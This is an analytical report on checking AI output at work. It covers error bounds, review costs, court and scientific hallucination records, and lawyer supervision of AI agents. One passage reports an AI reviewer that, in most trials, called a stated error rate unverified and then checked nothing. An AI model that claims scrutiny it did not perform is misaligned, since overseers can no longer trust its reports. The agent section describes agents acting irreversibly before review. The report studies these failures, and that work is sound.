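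The bound no longer holds after a model update, because the 60 clean summaries came from the old version. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, notes that providers update some models without changing their names, and that two commercial reviewing tools gave no version number. To maintain a 1% bound on a tool that changed four times a year, a firm would need 1,196 clean summaries a year.

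Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, doubts that sampling works for generated text at all. Lawyers already use sampling to test software that sorts a fixed set of documents by relevance. Williams argues that a generated document is a particular piece of writing and not a sample from anything, so a judgement about one doesn't carry over to another. This is a good objection to trusting a new brief because past ones were sound, since each brief makes a different argument. The objection is weaker for 1,000 summaries of similar leases, because a sample can be used to estimate the share that are faulty.

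### What remains after review

If 10% of items are wrong and reviewers catch 44% of the errors, the residual error is

0.10 × (1 − 0.44) = 0.056

so 5.6% of items are still wrong after review. To bring that down to 1%, the employer would need reviewers who catch 90% of errors or a tool that makes errors in fewer than 1.8% of items.

Adding reviewers is another option. Four people who each caught 44% of errors would together leave just under 1% of items wrong, but only if they missed errors independently. In practice, some errors are hard for everyone. Litvak put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model again found no additional errors. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so we don't know how many the pooled reviews would produce.

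The catch rate also depends on how long people spend checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this choice. Suppose it takes κ minutes on average to find an error that is present, R minutes to fix it, and c minutes to deal with the consequences if nobody finds it. The first minute of checking has roughly a 1/κ chance of finding an error that is there, which saves c − R minutes. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if the tool's error rate is above

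κ / (c − R)

In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find, ten to fix and 600 to deal with later, so checking saves time if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Showing that a tool's error rate is below this threshold takes 352 error-free drafts.

Above the threshold in Lijo's model, a worker who knows the error rate and checks for the ideal length of time misses errors in 0.85% of drafts, however good the tool is. The worker checks for about 12 minutes when the error rate is 10% and about four minutes when it is 2%, so a better tool saves time but doesn't improve the finished work. The constant 0.85% depends on how quickly the model assumes people find errors as they search, and it doesn't hold under other assumptions. Under a wider range of assumptions, people who underestimate the error rate check less and miss more errors. Few workplace policies give an error rate,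 so most employees have to guess.

Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs against company filings. In one test, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. The reviewer let no errors through when Lijo gave it the true rate, but 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure when Lijo told it the rate was 3%. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing. The experiment didn't test people, but a firm that uses AI reviewers shouldn't assume that an instruction to be sceptical will make them check.

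### When checking takes longer than the tool saves

AI drafting saves time only if

time saved on drafting > number of claims × time per check

Suppose a brief cites 30 cases, and a lawyer needs one minute to check that a case exists and ten minutes to check that it supports the brief. Checking that all 30 exist takes 30 minutes, and checking that they all support the brief takes five hours. If AI saves three hours of drafting, the lawyer saves two and a half hours overall by checking only that the cases exist, but loses two hours by checking only that they support the brief.

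Yuvaraj argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that this problem is general in legal practice, where the duty to check AI's output grows as AI makes lawyers more efficient, so the net value of using it is often negligible. Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis in a commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply in a Canadian legal magazine, objects that Yuvaraj has no time measurements and that lawyers have always had to verify work, including memos by junior colleagues. It also argues that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from a blank page. If a lawyer would have read all 30 cases anyway, using AI hasn't added those five hours. But the reply offers no timings either, and it says that many litigators don't read the cases they cite. For them, a support check is extra work,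 even if they should already have been doing it.

A reader commenting on the reply points out that it can take a long time to confirm an invented case doesn't exist, because the lawyer has to keep looking. The one-minute estimate therefore fits real cases better than invented ones. Liu and colleagues found that lawyers already give lack of time as a reason for not checking citations carefully. When they don't check, the work passes to opposing lawyers, court clerks and judges.

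Some studies have measured how long checking takes. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three people judged 1,952 claims in AI answers against web pages that the researchers had already selected. Each judgement took about three minutes. At that rate, checking the 150 claims in the battery report from the earlier example would take seven and a half hours instead of five.

Better links can make it much faster to check whether a source supports a claim. In *Attributable by Construction* (2026), reviewers took 31 seconds to check a claim when the tool cited a passage in the usual way, and nine seconds when it linked the claim to the exact words that supported it. At those rates, checking 150 claims would take about 78 minutes with the usual citations and 23 with the exact links. But a narrow link can lead a reviewer to miss an exception in the next paragraph, as in the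 example of the 30-day appeal deadline.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, estimate the effect on whole pieces of work. Experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. If an expert tries the model once and redoes the task whenever the result is unsatisfactory, the speed-up is

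404 / (M + 109 + (1 − w) × 404)

where M is the model's own working time in minutes and w is the share of drafts that are good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues used the share that experts preferred to a human's work. For GPT-5 this was 39%, which made experts 1.12 times as fast. For the older GPT-4o it was 12.5%, and experts would have been slower than if they had worked alone. The tool starts to save time when about 28% of drafts are good enough.

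Today's models should do better, but Lijo points out that review time still limits the gain. Even if a model produced perfect drafts instantly, experts who spent 109 minutes reviewing each one could work at most 3.7 times as fast.

Some tasks easily meet the condition. *EnterpriseVal* (2026) gives estimates for ten bank procedure documents, which took an average of 27.4 hours to write by hand and 10.6 hours with an AI tool. If those estimates include all the necessary checking, the bank saves almost 17 hours per document.

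The condition does not account for errors that go undetected. Lijo recalculates an experiment in which consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4 was bad at it. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner on average, but their share of wrong answers was 24.5 percentage points higher. Dividing 11.5 by 0.245 gives 47, so GPT-4 was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes to correct.

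### Tasks ranked by the cost of checking

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes that a little checking finds the obvious errors, while deeper checks need recalculation, outside sources or an expert and take steadily more effort. Workplace tasks show a similar pattern.

| Cost of checking | Question | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Does the case exist? Does the code pass its tests? | Search a database or run the tests |
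| Costly | Does the case support the claim? | Read the case with the claim in mind |
| As costly as doing the work | Did the tool leave anything out? | Go through the source material again |

The cheap checks answer narrow questions. Code can pass every test and still fail in a situation that nobody thought to test.

Williams argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. Litvak's results fit this argument, since all seven errors that no system caught were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers reported all their measures and exclusions, and none of the systems flagged its absence.

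However, a list from an independent source can make some omissions quick to find. A reviewer with a checklist of required disclosures would probably have noticed the missing statement within minutes. A patient's list of medicines can be used to check a clinical note in the same way. These lists work only for omissions that someone could anticipate. No standard checklist would include an unusual promise in a contract, so a reviewer would still have to read the contract to find it.

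Mathematical proofs can take almost no effort to check. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker then confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones. It doesn't matter how often the AI fails, because the checker rejects any proof with an invalid step. A person still has to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant to prove, but they don't have to check the proof itself.

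*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes something similar for law. An AI system would translate legal rules into a formal language, and a checker would certify that a result follows from them. This suits a rule such as a tax threshold. For questions that require judgement, the checker could confirm only that an argument covers every required factor in the right order and that its steps connect. That would catch some omissions, but reasonable lawyers could still disagree about the premises.

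Most office work has no specification that a program could test in this way. An employer can't define a useful market report or a fair performance review precisely enough for a checker to accept or reject one. Writing down everything a client needs could also take longer than writing the report, and some of those needs may become clear only when the client reads a draft.

Software can still do less rigorous checks cheaply. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), the cheapest models wrote an article of misinformation for about 0.1 cents, while fact-checking it with an AI system cost over 20 cents. That is more than 100 times the cost of writing it, but far less than an employer would pay a person for the same work.

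### Checking only the items that need it

People who can't check everything can concentrate on the items where a check is most valuable. A check's value is roughly the chance that the item is wrong, multiplied by the harm the error would cause and the reviewer's chance of catching it. Lonkar proposes a similar method that also accounts for how much staff can review. An analyst with one hour to check a battery report should therefore start with the sales forecast behind the client's investment and leave the year a company was founded until last.

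A Portuguese programme that reimburses people for energy-saving home improvements used software to choose what to check. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes how the programme handled about 80,000 applications, each with an average of 11 documents and more than 80 items to verify. GPT-4o extracted details from the documents, such as the amount on an invoice, and the system compared them with what the applicant had entered. It marked matching items as needing no verification and sent mismatches to a reviewer.

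On 200 test applications with about 7,000 fields, reviewers could skip manual checking for 76% of the fields. This figure includes fields where the system was obviously wrong, such as a misplaced digit, so someone still had to look at those. It also relies on an assessment of whether each result was correct, which reviewers wouldn't have in everyday use. The system's results were accurate 88% of the time. Marques and colleagues report that it rarely missed a real discrepancy, which is the most dangerous error because it leads the reviewer not to look.

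The 7,000 fields came from 200 applications, so they aren't 7,000 independent tests. Even if the system had made no dangerous errors in a random sample of 200 applications, the upper bound on the share of applications with a dangerous error would be 1.5%, or about 1,200 of the 80,000.

Reviewers' productivity rose by about 20%, much less than one might expect from the 76%, because they still had other work on each application. Some also stopped trusting the system after false alarms. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, which is encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that the software caused the drop.

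The task was well suited to this approach because each item had a definite answer in a document the model hadn't written. In the same project, GPT-4o classified companies' planned activities as marketing or organisational. This required more judgement, and the model agreed with human reviewers only about 70% of the time.

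## Surveys and incident records from workplaces

In surveys, employees report how much they check AI output, which calculations of the cost of checking can't establish. Court decisions, news reports and published reference lists record some of the errors that employees didn't catch.

### How much people say they check

*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of staff at a large teaching hospital in Timișoara, Romania, carried out between January and March 2026. The survey invited 315 doctors, nurses and public health specialists and received 126 usable answers. Fifty-six respondents (44.4%) used generative AI for clinical documentation at least once a week. Most of the 56 used ChatGPT, mainly for referral letters and discharge summaries, which other clinicians rely on when they take over a patient's care.

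These regular users said they checked an average of 70% of outputs line by line before entering them in the record. Sixty-four percent had come across at least one clinically relevant error, meaning one that could have affected a patient's care if left uncorrected. Users who trusted the tools more tended to check less, but the link was weak (correlation −0.31), with differences in trust accounting for about a tenth of the variation in checking.

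Users who had come across an error said they checked 74% of outputs, compared with 63.5% for those who hadn't. Stoiacovici and colleagues connect this with research in which people adjust their trust after seeing a tool fail. It could equally be that people who check more find more errors.

These findings rest on self-reports from 56 people at one hospital. Few doctors would want to admit that they file documents unread, so the real share of checked outputs may be lower than reported. A doctor who reads every line of a discharge summary without opening the patient's chart would also miss most omissions. The questionnaire counted omissions as errors, but respondents could report only those they had noticed. Stoiacovici and colleagues recommend that hospitals tell staff to compare drafts with the source record and look for what is missing.

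About three-quarters of users and a similar share of non-users were concerned about factual mistakes, whereas confidentiality worried 66% of non-users but only 30% of users. A warning about hallucinations may therefore do little to change who uses the tools. Only about one in five respondents knew of any institutional guidance on generative AI, so the 70% figure mostly describes what people do when they have no policy to follow.

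Junior doctors were the heaviest users. Of the 36 residents, 29 used generative AI every week, compared with 12 of the 34 senior doctors. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, wrong suggestions misled the least experienced radiologists most often.

The best-known cross-industry survey, a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About two-thirds of the employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. These answers are compatible with the Romanian ones, because an employee who checks nine outputs out of ten has still relied on one without checking it.

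Some early accounts help explain why guidance was so scarce. For *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025), Díaz, Shelby and colleagues held focus groups with 30 US technology workers in October and November 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release. One content strategist had joined a company where colleagues were using ChatGPT to write website text with "no guidelines at all". A worker who developed internal AI policies was changing them "almost weekly". An engineer pointed out that guidelines written for one version of a model may not apply to the next.

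A content manager in the same study described a tool that proposed a blog article on how to clean a microwave's filter. The manager said people have to throw those filters away. The suggestion had no citation to check, and a reviewer who knew nothing about microwaves would probably have approved it.

### How a case enters the court database

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a database of AI errors in court in April 2025. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin wanted to find out whether hallucinations were really a problem. By November 23, 2026, he had identified 2,334 cases.

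Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* normally includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found, or implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags information, with help from other lawyers. A press report that Currier quotes on a blog describes volunteers who set up alerts for phrases such as "fabricated cases" and "nonexistent cases".

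An error is therefore counted only if an opposing lawyer or a judge notices it, the judge discusses it in a decision, and someone finds that decision and sends it in.

Much of the database also falls outside any workplace policy. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that about 60% of it involves people representing themselves and 40% involves lawyers.

### Whether the fall in 2026 is real

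Robert gives these quarterly counts for 2026:

- 462 cases in the first quarter
- 435 in the second
- 376 in the third
- 117 so far in the fourth

Charlotin largely attributes the fall to better models and tools. This fits test results in which the best current models almost never invent statutes. However, the counts lag behind any improvement because courts take time to act. In one appeal to the Fifth Circuit, about five months passed between a faulty brief and the sanction for it. Many third-quarter decisions probably concern documents written in the spring or earlier.

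Late reporting could also produce a fall. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the database's total at the end of December 2025, and Vaquill AI, a legal software vendor, recorded the total in October 2026. Together with Charlotin's own page and Robert's article, these sources let readers trace the database's growth.

| Date | Total cases | Added per day since the previous date |
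|---|---|---|
| December 29, 2025 | About 712 | |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 | 3.4 |

The four quarterly counts add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But the database held only about 712 cases at the end of December 2025. If the quarterly counts go by the date of the decision, about 230 of the 944 earlier cases, or a quarter, entered the database after 2025.

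Delays still affect the recent figures. Charlotin added 150 cases between October 10 and November 23, but the fourth quarter has only 117 so far, so at least 33 of the additions belong to earlier quarters. The third quarter would match the first if its current count rose by another 86 cases, or 23%, which is plausible for a quarter that ended less than two months before November 23.

Robert's article appeared 54 days into the fourth quarter. At the same pace, the quarter would end with about 200 cases. If Charlotin had found only half of the decisions when the article appeared, the true total for the quarter would be about 400, slightly more than the third quarter's count.

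The slower growth of the total is better evidence of a real fall because it doesn't depend on how recent each decision is, though it is affected by how much time Charlotin and his volunteers spend searching. If the November total was already a week old when the article came out, the pace was about four a day and the slowdown was milder. Some real decline seems likely, but its size won't be clear until the late decisions have come in.

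### How big the problem is

Charlotin considers the number of cases modest. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* makes the same argument by comparing about 955 documented US cases with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023, a rate of about one in 41,000.

The comparison makes the problem look smaller than it is. LexBlog acknowledges that the 955 include only errors somebody caught. Many of the 40 million lawsuits, such as uncontested debt claims, probably never involved a brief that cited cases. It would be fairer to compare the 955 with the number of briefs drafted with AI, but nobody knows that number. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026) argues that the true number of incidents is likely much higher than public tracking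 suggests, and calls for mandatory reporting of sanctions.

Judges have been more pessimistic. In February 2026, Judge Elrod wrote for the Fifth Circuit in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the problem was "getting worse—not better" (Elrod, 2026). She added that it now often appears as false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, and less often as fake cases, which are easier to recognise.

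The court listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations in the brief in that appeal. Fifteen of the quotations came with citations to real decisions, and one was attributed to the other side's brief. The brief also claimed that an earlier decision had reversed a sanctions award, when it had affirmed one. Checking that the cited cases existed would have found nothing wrong. The lawyer said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, so the court searched free legal websites for the false quotations and found none of them. It ordered her to pay $2,500.

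A single brief is not enough evidence that subtle errors are replacing invented cases, and misrepresented cases are not new. Charlotin's entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, lists ten instances of fabricated case law and seven of misrepresented case law. If fabrication falls and misrepresentation stays at the same level, misrepresentation will make up a larger share of the errors.

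### Errors at organisations that had policies

*A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (Hale, June 2026) described AI hallucinations in the accounting and consulting firm's report. The article includes a warning about the rise of invented citations from GPTZero, which sells software for detecting them and so benefits from the publicity. In 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

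Both firms publish principles for trustworthy AI and advise clients on the subject. Such principles seldom tell authors to look up every reference. The failure was probably in the simplest step, checking before publication that the references existed.

In April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell said that AI hallucinations had caused the more than 40 errors in the court filing mentioned earlier, according to the New York Times. A reviewer who caught only 44% of errors, like the participants in the experiment with teaching videos, would have found about 18 and presumably stopped the filing. It is therefore more likely that no one reviewed the citations than that someone reviewed them carelessly. A firm of that size also has plenty of people who could have checked them.

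Lawyers sometimes don't check citations because they think the software has already done so. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes lawyers for the insurer State Farm who cited non-existent authorities in eight court filings. The lawyer who used the AI tool wrongly believed that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself. Her mistake is another reason to doubt Opinion 512's allowance for tools designed for legal practice.

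A different failure occurred at a law firm with an AI policy and more than 200 trained employees. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa reports that a lawyer who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee learned that quotations in his court filing did not exist. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate description of the cases in place. The court fined him $2,500 and did not penalize the firm. Because the cases were real, he needed to check whether they supported what he had written about them. He didn't do this even after the warning, when he knew exactly which passages were wrong.

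People who know about the risk don't always act on it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) mentions a reporter covering AI who lost his job after publishing quotations that an AI tool had invented. It attributes part of the problem to workload, because workers check less carefully when their employers expect more from them.

These incidents show that firms with principles, training and committees still release work that a basic check would have stopped. They are a poor basis for judging whether policies work, because nobody publishes the errors that a policy prevented.

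### Invented references in science

Scientific papers allow a much larger count because every paper has a reference list that can be checked against large indexes. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles.

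A program searched two large indexes for each title and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed items that weren't academic references, such as news stories, and repaired titles that the software had extracted badly. A final search on Google Scholar left a small number of references that nobody could match to a real work.

Some of these were not invented. Obscure journals and garbled titles already produced unmatched references before ChatGPT, at a fairly stable rate. Zhao and colleagues therefore counted only the increase:

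invented references ≈ (unmatched share now − unmatched share before ChatGPT) × number of references

By August 2025 the increase had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. In that month the four collections gained about 12,700 invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 for all of 2025, assuming that the trend continued from September to December. Their method can't identify which individual references are fake, but the link to AI is well supported because the increase was larger in papers whose abstracts had more signs of AI-assisted writing.

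The figure is probably too low, because Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. A citation to an invented paper would pass if enough authors had copied it from one another.

Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones, so a spot check can miss them. If a paper has 40 references and one is invented, a reader who looks up five at random has a 12.5% chance of finding it.

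The same data give a rough idea of how often professional reviewers catch invented references. Moderators at arXiv, who aren't there to audit reference lists, kept out about 21% of the invented references in submitted papers. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, where peer reviewers and editors had a chance to correct them. About 85% of the invented references were still there in the published versions. Authors may have dropped some of the other 15% for unrelated reasons, so the journals' catch rate was at most 15%. A reviewer can find these errors by searching for the title, which requires no scientific judgement.

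Searching for a cited title is becoming a less dependable way to check that the work exists. Google Scholar increasingly lists nonexistent works because other papers cite them, so an author who looks up an invented title may find an entry for it. Legal databases face a similar problem, and UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw places a notice on court decisions that mention hallucinated authorities, usually within a day or two of adding the decisions.

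### Why fabrications fill the records

Fabricated citations are the most common type of error in the court database, according to Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), followed by types such as misrepresented precedents and false quotations. It would be a mistake to conclude that AI tools fabricate more often than they misdescribe or omit. An error enters a record only if somebody notices it and can prove it, so a type's share of the record depends on both how common it is and how easy it is to detect:

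share of type i in the record = nᵢdᵢ / (n₁d₁ + n₂d₂ + … )

where n is the number of errors of a type and d is the fraction that someone detects.

Suppose a year's court filings contain 100 invented cases, 100 misdescribed cases and 100 omissions of an important decision. Courts and opposing lawyers detect 50% of the invented cases, 10% of the misdescribed cases and 1% of the omissions. The record then contains 50 invented cases, 10 misdescribed cases and one omission. Invented cases make up 82% of the recorded errors but only a third of all the errors in the filings.

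If better models reduce the invented cases to 20 and nothing else changes, recorded errors fall by about two-thirds, from 61 to 21, while the true number falls only from 300 to 220. A real decline in Charlotin's counts could therefore overstate how much more reliable court filings have become.

An invented case is much more likely to be detected than a misdescribed one because it is easy to expose and has no innocent explanation. A misdescribed case looks like ordinary bad lawyering, so the judge may never ask whether AI was involved, and volunteers who search for the phrase "nonexistent cases" won't find the resulting decision.

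The Fifth Circuit's own opinion has a loose citation of this kind. The court states that the hallucination problem "has no end in sight" because of how AI programs are trained and built, and cites OpenAI's summary of research by Kalai and colleagues. The researchers do trace fabrication to training, but they also argue that it is avoidable. No tracker would count this citation as an error, and reasonable readers could disagree about whether it is one.

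The court database can record almost no omissions because it includes only cases of reliance on hallucinated content, and a brief that leaves out a controlling decision contains none. In a hospital, a diagnosis missing from a letter may come to light only when a patient is harmed, and by then nobody may connect the omission with the software that drafted the letter. Yet Stoiacovici and colleagues cite a blinded comparison of 100 discharge summaries in which the AI-written ones contained more errors than the doctors' did, mostly because of omissions.

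Misgrounding appears in the records more often than this reasoning might suggest. In the tracker figures Demir cites, 42% of court matters included it. One likely reason is that an invented case draws attention to the rest of the document. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the misrepresented cases were in the same litigation as the fabricated ones. A misrepresented case in an otherwise clean brief is much more likely to go unnoticed. Zhao and colleagues believe that real citations that don't support the claim are also the more common problem in science, but their method detects only titles that don't exist.

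### Whether policies learned from the records

Reported incidents explicitly influenced some rules. According to Elrod's opinion, the Fifth Circuit set up a committee on AI after *Mata* and other reports of invented cases, and the committee drafted the certificate the court later dropped. Panasonic Connect's guidebook uses an incident of this kind to explain fabrication, and the Colorado judge's standing order requires a check that cited cases exist, which was missing in the most famous incidents.

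Other documents can't have based their descriptions of AI errors on court records. Fisher Phillips' sample policy dates from June 2023, the month of the *Mata* sanctions, and already lists outdated information and bias. NHS England's warning about missing information comes from safety engineering, where organisations traditionally list possible failures before any occur.

A law firm also has a sound reason to concentrate on invented cases, because courts punish those most readily. A policy with that emphasis protects the firm from sanctions and embarrassment better than it protects clients, who may never find out that a misread case led to wrong advice or that a contract summary left out the most important clause.

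Rules change as new kinds of error are recorded. The Tenth Circuit's new certificate covers the same kinds of error that the Fifth Circuit found in the *Fletcher* brief. Court decisions will probably never prompt a similar rule for omissions, because they rarely record any.

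## AI agents, where the failure is an action

Fisher Phillips' sample policy tells employees to verify any response they intend to rely on or use. Like most workplace rules, this instruction assumes that a response has no effect until somebody acts on it. A doctor has a last chance to find an error before signing a note, as does a lawyer before filing a brief or an engineer before sealing a drawing.

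An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps, often without anyone approving each step. It may send an email, file a form, delete a record or buy goods itself. Someone who reviews its work afterwards can find a mistake but may not be able to undo it. A firm can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't take back an email that the other side in a lawsuit has read.

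The usual calculation of residual error assumes that every error waits for a reviewer. If a share a of the errors takes effect before anyone looks, then

harmful errors = error rate × [a + (1 − a) × (1 − catch rate)]

Suppose an agent gets 20 of 1,000 requests wrong and its reviewer catches 90% of errors. If every result waits for review, two errors do harm. If half of the errors take effect before review, 11 do harm, and a perfect reviewer could have prevented only one of those.

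### A wrong decision at the third of twelve steps

Client intake, the handling of enquiries from possible clients, is one of the State Bar of California's examples of work that an agent can do autonomously. Suppose a woman writes to a law firm after falling on the steps of a public library. Claims against the city have a six-month deadline, while other injury claims have two years. The firm's agent follows these steps:

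1. Read the enquiry.
2. Check whether the firm already represents the other side.
3. Identify who owns the property.
4. Work out the deadline for a claim.
5. Rate the urgency.
6. Choose a lawyer.
7. Email the woman about the deadline and what happens next.
8. Ask her for photographs and medical records.
9. Open a file.
10. Enter the deadline in the calendar.
11. Write a summary for the lawyer.
12. Add the summary to the lawyer's queue.

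At step 3, the agent wrongly records the private company that manages the building as its owner. Every later step follows correctly from that answer. The agent calculates a two-year deadline, rates the case as not urgent and tells the woman she has plenty of time.

When the lawyer reads the summary a few weeks later, its deadline matches the one in the calendar because both depend on step 3. To find the error, the lawyer would have to return to the woman's message, notice the word "library" and ask who owns it. Meanwhile, the woman may have stopped worrying about the deadline.

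An agent also has more chances to make a mistake in a long task. If each of the 12 steps had an independent 1% chance of error, about 11% of enquiries would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹²). An agent may notice and fix an earlier mistake, which would lower this figure.

The outcome could be worse if the agent decided at step 3 that the firm doesn't take such cases and sent a refusal. No summary would reach a lawyer, so a firm that checked a random sample of summaries would miss the mistake unless it also sampled the refusals.

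Approving every step would use up the time the agent saves. If the lawyer handles 40 enquiries a day and each needs 12 one-minute approvals, the approvals would take eight hours. The email at step 7 is the first step that affects someone outside the firm, and approving only that step would take 40 minutes a day. But the lawyer would still have to compare the email with the original enquiry, because the email looks fine by itself.

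### What bar associations let agents do

National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026) argues that once AI can act, lawyers must control what it may do as well as check what it wrote. Meyers and Adler (2026), of the large US law firm Akerman, similarly argue in *Who supervises the system?* that lawyers now have to supervise "a system of delegated decisions" instead of a single answer.

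The American Bar Association's rules were partly ready for AI agents. In 2012, it changed the title of Model Rule 5.3 from "Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance", and the comments now cover services that use technology. But Meyers and Adler point out that the profession designed supervision for people and for tools with a limited function. An agent has no licence that can be revoked, and it can act across a whole workflow.

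At the request of the state's Supreme Court, California's 2026 guidance goes further. A State Bar memo, *Agenda Item 6.3*, calls the section on agents the most substantive addition. The guidance forbids lawyers to let AI systems file documents autonomously, communicate with a court or make representations on a lawyer's behalf. It allows agents to make substantive legal determinations or communicate legal advice only with "meaningful lawyer supervision and review".

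Under these rules, a lawyer would have to review the email about the deadline before the agent sent it. The State Bar also holds lawyers responsible for reviewing and approving "all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". Because this list includes "decisions", it covers the mistake at step 3 as well as the documents that follow from it.

The guidance doesn't explain how intake can be autonomous if a lawyer approves every decision. One workable reading is that the agent may collect information and arrange appointments, while a lawyer decides what kind of claim the person has.

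The guidance also says that lawyers need to oversee a system more closely as it becomes more autonomous. This is sensible, but the guidance doesn't specify how much oversight each level of autonomy requires. A firm that stops approving each email an agent sends would know that it needs other safeguards, but not which ones would be enough.

Its advice on access is easier to apply. Lawyers must understand when an agent may act without a prompt and what data it can use, and they must limit its access to email, client files and other internal systems. A firm can check these settings before the agent handles its first enquiry.

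The New York State Bar Association gives AI agents their own guideline, 9E, "Agentic AI and Systems Authorized to Act". It is one of the supervision guidelines, but it is separate from Guideline 9D, which covers nonlawyers, vendors and automated systems. 9E's title emphasizes the agent's authority to act, which a firm has to define before the agent starts work.

Florida may set stricter limits on agents. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reports on a proposed advisory opinion under which agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything that calls for a lawyer's own judgement. A bar committee was due to vote on it in the second week of December 2026, and a final vote was likely in the spring.

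The Florida proposal also shows how a clerical request can give an agent wide powers. A lawyer might ask an agent to manage a calendar, and the agent could assign other agents to read the lawyer's emails, record meetings, notify invitees and draft agendas. A lawyer who thinks of the job as scheduling may not realise that it involves recording a confidential conversation.

The proposal recommends telling clients when they are communicating with an AI program. If the firm also told people making enquiries, the woman would have some reason to question the deadline. But she came to a law firm because she doesn't know the rules, so her judgment is a poor substitute for a lawyer's review.

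### Whether California's draft rules cover agents

California's proposed amendments to its conduct rules do not mention agents, although the Supreme Court had asked the drafting committee to address them. In *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, Stephens (2026) calls this a deliberate choice and a mistake. Stephens works for Steno, a company that sells technology to lawyers, and so has an interest in rules that make agents practical to use.

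The dispute is mainly about the phrase "any output generated by the technology", which the proposed comment on competence uses to describe what lawyers must verify. If "output" means the finished product, a lawyer could verify it without seeing a mistake the agent made along the way. If it means every intermediate result, the lawyer would have to redo the agent's work. Stephens also asks who counts as the supervisor when an agent runs overnight.

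The committee's approach is based on the theory that AI sharpens lawyers' existing duties rather than creating new ones. A duty that covers any output of any technology includes agents without naming them, and it won't need rewriting whenever vendors release a new kind of product.

This is a good reason not to write a rule for each product, but it doesn't settle whether an action is an output. The State Bar's own guidance covers systems that generate "outputs, recommendations, or actions", which suggests that an action is not an output. The comment is also limited to work for a client, so it doesn't cover a person who never becomes a client because an agent wrongly turned them away.

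Stephens suggests that regulators might eventually decide that thoroughly verifying the final output is enough. Checking only the output would save time but miss the library error, because the final summary looks correct. A rule about when to check would help more. The guidance already has one for court filings, which a lawyer must approve before the agent sends them.

### Agents in medicine, engineering and company rules

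Older rules in medicine and engineering apply to some AI agents without mentioning them. The American Medical Association's policy requires a physician to do the final review of records that AI creates, so an agent shouldn't add a note to a patient's record by itself. An agent that chose a beam and sent the drawing to a builder would break the rule that an engineer must be in responsible charge of a design.

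One rule protects clinical notes and the other sealed drawings. They help less when an agent cancels a patient's follow-up appointment or orders the wrong steel, because those actions produce neither document.

Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services requires customers who build applications on them to put strong technical controls on inputs and outputs, "including decisions made and actions taken". This requirement applies even when an application acts autonomously. Because the controls must be technical, a clause telling staff to be careful wouldn't satisfy it.

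Microsoft's responsible AI transparency report also describes changes to the company's internal standard, which now has separate chapters for developers and deployers and adapts its safeguards to agents. Separate chapters make sense for the intake agent because the law firm knows which steps reach the public and the model's developer probably doesn't.

### Systems that exceed their authority

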